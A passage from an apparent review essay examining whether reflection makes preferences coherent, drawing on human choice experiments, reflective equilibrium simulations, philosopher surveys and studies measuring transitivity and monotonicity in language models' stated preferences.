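| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49 | 21 | 29 | 1 |
| All six rules | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| The six opposites | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |

When people resolved a conflict, they usually changed the choice and kept the principle. The results for transitivity are the best laboratory evidence here that people want to get rid of cycles. Subjects changed their choices to fit transitivity in about 27 of 41 conflicts, and simply dropped the rule in only two. In the 22 conflicts with the opposite rule, which demands a cycle, no subject kept the rule and changed their choices to fit it.

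Independence did much worse, and subjects left almost half of the conflicts unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that subjects revised least often for the three rules that involve mixing lotteries, but can't tell whether subjects disagreed with these rules or just found it harder to see how their choices broke them.

Some people may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity with a given axiom and 40% at their last, though the difference might be due to chance. In a version that charged $1 for turning down a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. As the second section explained, repair takes effort, and a subject had little to gain from resolving another conflict. The lotteries paid at most $30, and the experimenters paid for only one decision.

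### Slips, new preferences and unsettled choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that when people revise a choice, the original was a mistake, because they know more about the rule and its implications when they revise. This is plainly right for some conflicts. Someone who gives two different answers to the same question and then makes them match has probably corrected a slip or settled something they had not thought about much.

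Other apparent repairs may not involve incoherent preferences. The subjects had to choose one lottery from each set, and the experiment could not detect indifference. Someone with no preference among three lotteries might pick at random from each pair. Two of the eight possible combinations of picks form a cycle, so a quarter of such people would appear to have cyclic preferences. If they later changed one pick, they would appear to have repaired their preferences, even though those preferences were never cyclic.

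Random error could also make choices look more coherent on a second attempt. If each person answers a pair of questions consistently 80% of the time, about 80% of those who fail will succeed when asked again, even without any explanation. This is less of a problem for Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose subjects had to change an earlier answer. But the experimenters did not let subjects revise choices that already satisfied a rule, partly to avoid tiring them. It is therefore impossible to tell how many consistent choices the subjects would have made inconsistent.

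The opposite rules help measure how far people were just following whatever rule they were shown. In the laboratory, subjects who resolved a conflict between their choices and an opposite rule usually dropped the rule, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenter. The online version, which had 500 participants and covered only independence and its opposite, is less reassuring. Three quarters of the participants adopted independence, but one quarter adopted its opposite.

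| Online experiment | Conflicts | Left inconsistent | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

These participants were just as willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule as a good one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to online participants paying less attention. The finding makes the independence result look like weaker evidence that people agree with the axiom.

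The online participants also took a short test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%, so they were about equally likely to give up either. The more reflective group thus favoured the rule less strongly, though one would expect the opposite if reflection by itself led people to accept independence. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for the rule, but its members may equally have thought about it less.

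Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also ask people for their preferences over axioms and gambles, then let them revise both. They distinguish patterns of revision that have a clear interpretation from those that do not. For instance, someone who drops the axiom and also changes the choice could be correcting two mistakes or answering carelessly. The paper's 2026 version contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces the axioms in abstract terms, with experiments that confront people directly, as Slovic and Tversky did. The difference may matter a great deal, because people mostly like independence when they see it as a pattern of coloured circles, but many reject it when they see what it implies for a particular choice.

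Experimenters usually observe people revising their choices within a single session. Savage's old preference still appealed to him after he decided it was wrong, so people who change a choice in the laboratory may later change it back. To find out whether a person has a new preference, experimenters would have to test them again weeks later with a different pair of gambles, without mentioning the axiom.

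### Charging for an inconsistency

People lose very little by ignoring an inconsistency in a questionnaire. Experimenters can raise the cost by exploiting it, and have often done so with preference reversals. In a standard example, one bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The other has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet when offered both, but set a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each separately.

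In an interview from the early research on preference reversals, one person valued Bet A at 550 points and Bet B at 400, but firmly preferred B. The person suggested that this might come from liking the sure thing. When the experimenter pressed them to lower their price for A, the person objected that A was not worth less. The experimenter then proposed a money pump. Someone with these attitudes will buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, and sell B back for 400. They lose 150 points each round and end up with no bet.

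Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) brought arbitrage into the study of preference reversals in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Chu and Chu (1990) then reported that reversals subsided in simpler, more market-like settings (*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*). Many later experiments also found that such anomalies became rarer or less systematic as people gained market experience.

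A person can escape the pump by lowering their price for A to 400 points or less, raising their price for B to 550 or more, or starting to choose A over B. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated. If the person in the interview had cut their price for A from 550 to 390 points, the pump would have stopped working and they would still have preferred B to A.

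It is unclear whether this counts as a change of preference. If someone thought Bet A was worth 550 points and now thinks it is worth 390, their preference between the bet and money has changed. But the pump takes money from people by making them pay the high prices they quote, so quoting lower prices is an obvious way to stop losing, even for someone whose preferences haven't changed.

Cherry and colleagues have some evidence that people learn more than how to avoid an immediate loss. People who became more consistent under market-like discipline were also more consistent in settings without a market, where nobody could exploit them, including hypothetical choices and lotteries over environmental outcomes. Omohundro expected competitors to remove only the irrationality they were exploiting, so these people generalised further than he predicted. But they may only have learned a habit of quoting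 low prices, which would carry over in the same way. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by checking whether people also lowered their prices for bets on which they had never shown a reversal.

Other results suggest that people's prices are less reliable than their choices. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals when people made choices than when they named prices, both in markets and when they decided alone. Seeing the two answers together may not be enough for people to reconcile them. In an experiment on attitudes to risk, people's prices and choices still implied different attitudes even when they could review both at once and change them. Economists have also found that some kinds of market introduce inconsistencies that people did not show beforehand.

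### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

Even if people make their prices consistent with one another, the prices may have no firm basis. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness. They showed business students several products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and some bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it.

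The digits had nothing to do with the products, but they strongly affected the prices students offered. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet the prices made sense in relation to each other. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

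Another experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no familiar market price. The experimenters first asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to it for 10 cents, and another group whether they would do so for 50 cents. They then asked both groups how much they would have to be paid to listen for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for more, but both groups wanted more money to listen for longer. The size of the first figure's effect is in doubt, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a much weaker one when they repeated the experiment in 2014.

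Where the effect does occur, coherence is weaker evidence that a person has got their preferences right. A student who offers $56 for the keyboard and $20 for the trackball is as coherent as one who offers $16 and $6, and neither could be exploited by a money pump. If a person's first answer sets all the later ones, their final preferences depend on where they happened to start, much as the ranking in the earlier four-option example depended on the order of reflection.

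A money pump could still exploit changes over time. Someone who buys the keyboard for $56 with one number in mind and sells it for $16 a month later with another in mind loses $40. Their stated prices are consistent within each day, so they could find the problem only by remembering what they had said the month before.

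## Observation and simulation: whether reflection settles

An experiment lasts an hour or two, which is little time to put one's preferences in order. But critics of the argument for self-repair can point to people who notice inconsistencies in what they want, think about them on and off for decades, and still die with preferences that no utility function fits. They can argue that if reflection led to coherence, someone would have become coherent by now.

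How much this counts against the argument depends on how the reflection fails. A person may stop early, when more thought would have removed more inconsistencies. Omohundro expected agents to stop wherever a repair would use more resources than it saved, so stopping early is consistent with his version of the argument, though the agent falls short of full coherence.

A person may also drift, changing their mind repeatedly without returning to an earlier view. They can still be coherent at every moment, like the keyboard buyer whose prices changed within a month, so drift counts against the argument only if the inconsistencies last as long as the drift.

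Cycling is more damaging. In a cycle, each repair creates a new inconsistency, until the person returns to their original preferences. Even if every repair seemed worthwhile, the seventh premise, that repeated repairs end in coherence, would be false.

Lastly, people may settle on different preferences. As with the alternative repairs of a single preference cycle, this makes their values harder to predict but doesn't stop each person from becoming coherent.

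Someone's preferences could also settle and still be incoherent, which would be the clearest counterexample. One participant in an online debate reported that reflection had only confirmed that their preferences violated the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A defender of the argument can always answer that such a person hasn't reflected enough. But unless the defender says how much reflection would be enough, no observation could count against the prediction.

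### Fitting principles to judgements

Reflective equilibrium is philosophers' name for the state in which reflection is supposed to end. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method for reaching it as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes how the method works. You start with your views on a topic and look for a few principles that would account for them. Where the two conflict, you adjust the views, the principles or both, and repeat until they fit.

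The philosopher Andreas Freivogel gives an example with three starting judgements. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone fits the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. You could give up the second judgement, or keep all three and try a subtler principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect.

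According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls thought people have considered judgements at every level of generality, so a person's confidence in transitivity could be one of the judgements they weigh. Savage did something similar when he gave up a choice between gambles to keep the sure-thing principle. A follower of Allais could instead keep the choice and give up the principle, and would also reach equilibrium. A person can therefore be in reflective equilibrium without having coherent preferences, so evidence that reflection settles supports the seventh premise only if the preferences it settles on are coherent.

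### Philosophers who have already thought about it

Professional philosophers have spent longer than most people on trolley problems, so their judgements should be close to settled if anyone's are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in random order. In one, someone saves five people by switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone either pushes a person into the boxcar's path or drops them into it through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

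The table shows the percentage who gave both of their cases the same rating.

| Group | Switching case first | Switching case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the pushing case | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone who saw the trapdoor case | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either case | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers, either case | 42 | 52 |

The ethicists' larger shift could be due to chance, but nothing suggests their training protected them. Philosophers as a whole were about as sensitive to order as everyone else, and the study was big enough to detect even a small difference.

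The experimenters told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also had just as large an effect on the 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

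Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and the choice is between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a 1 in 4 chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers seeing a problem like this for the first time, 32% chose the gamble when the options were stated as lives saved, and 79% when they were stated as deaths. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

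Part of the order effect may come from people trying to be consistent. Ratings of the switching case moved most, from an average of 3.2 when it came first to a harsher 4.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned pushing someone seem to adjust their view of switching to match. This resembles the path dependence in List's model, where earlier verdicts constrain later ones. If this is what happened, people were repairing a conflict, but the repair depended on which case they saw first.

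Philosophers' principles were steadier than their judgements about cases. About 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect whichever order they had seen the cases in, although an earlier study by the same researchers had found that order affected this endorsement too. Order did affect support for a different principle: after the trapdoor case, 32% of philosophers said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% after the pushing case.

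Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared different people on one occasion, so they could not observe anyone's opinions drifting or cycling. Less than a minute of extra thought per case also does not show what years of reflection would do. The study is a problem for the argument because the third premise requires an agent to detect its own inconsistencies, and the philosophers who considered their opinions stable had no sign that anything needed repair.

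### Eleven years of opinions

Two surveys, from 2009 and 2020, provide a longer record. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including 30 from the 2009 survey. PhilPapers hosts the results and compares the two years in several ways, including by tracking the people who answered both times.

Those people's collective opinions hardly changed. For most answers, the swing (the change in an answer's popularity relative to the other answers to the same question) was under two percentage points. The largest swing was 5.9 points, towards not switching the trolley. Bourget and Chalmers take the figures to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views.

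The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a swing is a net change. If a tenth of the group had moved from free will to determinism and another tenth had moved the other way, the swing would be zero. The published swings therefore cannot rule out drift or cycling in individual philosophers' views. They do make it unlikely that reflection was steadily moving these philosophers towards any one set of answers.

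Answers from similar departments shifted somewhat more between 2009 and 2020, by up to 7.5 points, and the more popular answer changed on two questions. Some of this shift came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey, rather than from philosophers changing their minds.

The members also still disagree widely. Asked in 2020 what makes a life go well, 53% favoured a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires and 13% pleasure or experience. On practical reason, 39% sided with Aristotle, 31% with Hume and 19% with Kant. They could all read the same arguments, and 70% of them thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. These figures suggest that people settle on different views, if they settle at all, but they are weak evidence of whether each person's own views are consistent.

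### Models in which reflection has to stop

Simulations can follow the same agent from many starting points, which no survey can do. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model in which an agent accepts or rejects sentences on a topic and looks for a theory that implies the ones it accepts. It scores each combination of commitments C and theory T by

Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness.

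Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences, and faithfulness is higher when the agent has kept more of its initial commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent first picks the theory with the highest score given its commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

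Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always reaches a fixed point, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations. In 500 runs with random initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest score possible from that start. In another 500 runs with random weights, 88% of the fixed points did.

The fixed point an agent reaches can depend on chance. In one example with seven sentences, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out sentence 6. Sentence 2 implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and rules out sentence 4. An agent that starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can build its theory on sentence 1 or sentence 2. The two options score equally, so the program picks one at random, and that pick determines whether the agent gives up sentence 4 or sentence 6.

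Freivogel used the model to measure how common this is, running it on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each, with two random starting points per topic. The runs used weights that tended to produce full equilibria, where the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
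| Of those, starting points that led to only one | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs of starting points, each leading to only one, that led to the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| Pairs of initial positions that could be true together | 7% |
| Pairs of final positions that could be true together | 31% |

Almost a quarter of the agents that could reach a full equilibrium could have reached a different one from the same start by breaking ties differently. Agents with different starts usually ended with different positions, though they contradicted each other less often than at the start. Freivogel attributes this decrease to the preference for systematic theories, because few theories are both simple and far-reaching.

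A further test ran 30 topics from every possible starting point. On a typical topic, about 870 starts led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Yet on every topic, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so knowing that an agent had reached equilibrium would not reveal its view on any particular sentence.

The exact percentages may not mean much. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform, because the results depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

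A deeper limitation is that the proof depends on the agent ranking every possible state of mind by a single number and never moving to a lower one, which forces reflection to stop. An agent with cyclic preferences over its own repairs has no such ranking. The model also fixes the sentences in advance, whereas people keep meeting new arguments. The model therefore shows that an agent with a coherent standard for judging its views will settle, but not whether an agent without such a standard would acquire one.

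In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), an agent meets cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and the agent's rule covers every case close enough to a central one. Suppose the rule covers YYYN and any case that differs from it in one feature. The agent then meets NYYY, which differs in two but intuitively belongs. Moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY would include it. Both changes are minimal, but the two new rules differ on six of the sixteen possible cases. The agent could also loosen its rule, ignore the intuition or put the case off.

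Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed this model so that every agent settles. An agent never reverses a verdict and considers each case at most twice. Without the second limit, an agent whose intuitions fit no rule could keep reclassifying the same cases forever. This kind of cycling would most damage the argument for self-repair.

Groups of ten agents that started with different rules reached nearly ten different equilibria. Groups that shared a starting rule reached fewer, but the number rose as more of the cases came with intuitions, since each conflict gave the agents another chance to diverge. The number stayed low only when the agents also shared the order of the cases, the proportion of cases with intuitions, a ranking of which features mattered most, and their habits for resolving conflicts. The agents never talked to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that they would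 agree more if they did, as judges do when they follow precedent. But agents can also reach agreement by copying whoever spoke first, even if the first speaker is wrong.

### Reflection without a privileged end point

The agents in these models have a standard for what counts as an improvement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person reflecting on their values may have no such standard. He is criticizing the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after an ideal process of reflection.

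An agent with a utility function written inside it would hardly need the process, since it could look up its values. People have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, so the process has to create an answer from these. On this view, there are no values independent of the process, so nobody can test a process by checking whether it gets the values right.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this might refuse to read it, as a kind of brainwashing. After reading it, the same person would think it had enlightened them. Each time, the person judges the novel by the values they hold then. In a more extreme case, a version of you with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with intricate machinery, for reasons you could never follow. You would prefer a world of happy puppies.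 Your enlarged self says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and you have to decide whether it understands more than you do or has simply turned into something else.

The best case for a privileged end point appeals to full information. Someone who knew everything would make no mistakes about how to get what they want and would have nothing left to learn. Carlsmith finds this appealing, but knowing everything would include knowing the novel, and the order in which a person learned things might affect what they came to value. If you use your present attitudes to choose the idealisation process, you bring in any conflicts among them, while using your idealised attitudes is circular because you need the process to find out what they are.

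A later post, *Whose expected value?*, discusses how effective altruists judge which projects do the most good. It accepts that there is probably no single privileged process, and lists this among the difficulties in saying what an ideal agent would believe.

An agent can still become coherent. One of Carlsmith's examples is a traveller with cyclic preferences among New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, who would put the cities in a consistent order if she thought about the losses her preferences expose her to. His argument casts doubt only on the idea that one order is the correct one for her. But it also gives an agent a reason to stop reflecting early. The altruist who leaves the novel unread is refusing a change they would welcome afterwards, and an agent might refuse a large repair to its preferences for the same reason.

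### From people to other agents

Armstrong and his co-authors used people to test Omohundro's prediction that almost any system would work to become rational. They argued that an AI system could have any motivation that a person has, so if the prediction were right, people should work to become rational too, but many don't. Some neglect their reasoning for other pleasures, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan.

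One critic replied that Omohundro treats rationality as a means to an agent's ends, so trading some of it for pleasure is no more a counterexample than spending wages on a trip to Tahiti. This reply works for people who would lose more by reforming than by staying as they are, but not for those who would gain from reforming and still don't make the effort.

The test is also weak because an agent could share a person's motives but not a person's limits. People cannot edit their preferences directly, so Savage's rejected choice kept its appeal. They also forget why they changed their minds, which lets old preferences return and could lead to cycles. Death stops them early, whether or not they were making progress. People usually lose little by being incoherent, so the fourth premise, that these losses outweigh the effort of repair, may be false for most people most of the time. A system that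 could rewrite a preference, keep a record of its reasons and run for centuries might succeed even if people fail.

Even the philosophers' failure to notice the effect of order may depend on a human limit, since a person who has already seen the pushing case cannot judge the switching case as if they hadn't. A program could start two identical copies of itself, show them the cases in opposite orders and compare their answers. Different answers would show that its judgement depended on the order, but the program would still have to decide which answer to keep.

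Removing the limits would also bring new risks. An agent that lives longer has more time to drift, and one that can edit itself can make a bad change permanent. A more capable agent would probably have views about more things, which would greatly increase the number of positions it could hold. Freivogel notes that one detailed study of a single ethical principle involved over a hundred sentences. Since an agent can accept, reject or ignore each one, a hundred sentences allow 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, positions, compared with 2,187 for the seven sentences in the simulations. Freivogel expects ties and competing end points to multiply accordingly.

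Some theory covers agents that can revise themselves repeatedly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that repeatedly picks one of a language model's answers and draws a new one in light of all the others. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the procedure comes to favour sets of answers that fit together well. The frequency of each set settles, but single answers can keep changing. Coherence here means how well a model's answers predict one another, so a model could be coherent in this sense while consistently expressing preferences that violate independence.

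People are the only reflective agents with a long record, and their continued incoherence is evidence against the claim that any agent able to reflect will soon become coherent. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about agents that can easily rewrite their preferences and lose a lot if they don't. Grace's impression was that people become more coherent with time, which would suggest that pressure toward coherence exists even where it is too weak to make them fully coherent. The PhilPapers surveys cannot confirm this, because they track which views people hold, not how well each person's views fit together. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people the same sets of choices years apart and count the violations of coherence each time.

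## Experiments on language models

Counting violations of coherence is easier with language models than with people. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can ask it thousands of questions without one answer influencing the next. But this also means the model is never shown its conflicting answers together. These experiments can therefore test whether a model's preferences are coherent, but not whether the model would try to fix an incoherence.

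### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The experimenters asked each question several times in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies, allowing each outcome's utility to vary randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

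P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. However, 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would still leave roughly 100,000 cycles. If the fitted utilities are roughly right, most of these involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, where a little noise can reverse a choice.

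Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries, and found that larger models assigned a lottery a utility closer to the average utility of its prizes than smaller models did. This is some evidence that larger models satisfy independence, but a small average error could still hide violations like those in the Allais paradox, where the gambles are close in value.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. The study treats a model as having more complete preferences when it answers more decisively, but someone with a preferential gap between law and music would also have to answer "A" or "B". A model that picks each option half the time may be indifferent or have a gap, and one that always picks the same option may just have a habit. The small-improvement test could help distinguish these cases.

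### Preferences that do not motivate

A fitted ranking can predict a model's choices without affecting anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models in four domains, such as which animal species to save and which policies to adopt. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

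The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promises.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
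|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on the quality of the models' writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the result was indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since asking them for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to some consequences, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful.

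This matters for the fifth premise, that an agent takes a loss as a reason to change its preferences. If a model ranks A above A− when asked, but the difference doesn't motivate it, ending up with A− may not motivate it to change its preferences either. But the model might instead be like a conscientious translator, who does the same work for every client and still has opinions about which charities deserve money. Such a model might act on its preferences when choosing directly between outcomes, as in a money pump.

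### Ladders

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" based on Mazeika's outcomes. Each ladder has an original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They had each model compare every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, which gave 3,000 series of seven win rates per model. A series passes their main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

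On average, only 59.5% of series passed. Yet when models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but did not consistently favour it against other things.

Six of the models ran both with reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it. The last two columns give the share of series in which choices showed a statistically reliable trend across the steps.

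| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning | Trend without reasoning | Trend with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

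Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size had no consistent effect. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 beat the largest both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, though they did not test this.

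A model can fail the strict monotonicity test even if its preferences contain no cycle. For example, a model fails if it picks step 4 over some statement 95% of the time and step 5 over it 90% of the time, although it prefers both steps to the statement. If the rates were 60% and 40%, it would prefer step 4 to the statement, the statement to step 5, and step 5 to step 4, and a trader could exploit this cycle. The score counts both cases as failures, but many failures were probably mild, because a curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely in most models.

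The test is also lenient because a model passes with a flat line if it picks the ladder's outcome every time, whichever step it sees. Such a model could have a strong preference or could be ignoring the differences between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the fewest series with a reliable trend, and reliable trends became rarer in all six models when they used reasoning. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from more extreme choices, which leave less room for a dip.

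In either case, the models did not repair their preferences. They received each question separately, so a model that was reasoning could not see its other answers and reconcile them. Reasoning may have helped it apply the same considerations to each question.

### One ranking or several

Most studies treat a model's cyclic preferences as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people a runaway car might kill.

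Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of independent noise affects every option, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the experimenters kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

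This doesn't contradict the 94.4% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found. A ranking with that accuracy gets about 1 choice in 18 wrong, and Chawla tests whether such errors look random. A single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the errors that a trader could exploit.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may have several coherent rankings and switch between them from one answer to the next. If it used the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally often, it would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Like the board of three directors, it would have cyclic preferences overall even though each ranking was consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings varied by subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe its choices on the moral dilemmas, while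 its choices on the jokes required about three.

Whether such a model is exploitable depends on how long it keeps a ranking. If it drew a new one for each of the dean's three trades, it would accept all three 30% of the time. If it kept the same ranking for a whole conversation, it would never complete the cycle. To repair its preferences, the model would have to choose one of its rankings or decide how much weight to give each, rather than find a mistaken preference and reverse it.

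Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that models choose from a mixture of rankings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven different principles, and each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two orders. The experimenters read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before it could do any reasoning. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted one ranking, but it followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8. A mixture of rankings could have produced the probabilities in only 13 sets. The studies may both be right, since a mixture can predict choices better than one ranking and still fail an exact test like this, but then some of the models' incoherence has another source.

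Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For three of those models, the average ranking did not match any of the 12 sets.

| | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks A over C | Favoured answers |
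|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 70% | 40% | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% | A over B, B over C, A over C |

The model's preferences are cyclic in either order of presentation, but averaging over the two orders gives the ranking A, B, C. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference. This is reasonable for finding out what a model tends to favour, but a trader makes an offer in one particular order and could still exploit the cycle.

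How coherent a model's preferences are also depends on what it is choosing between. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that twelve models' choices between investments were almost perfectly transitive. Each investment had only an expected return and a measure of risk, so a simple formula could rank them all. Even then, moving an option to another place in the list, or adding one that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

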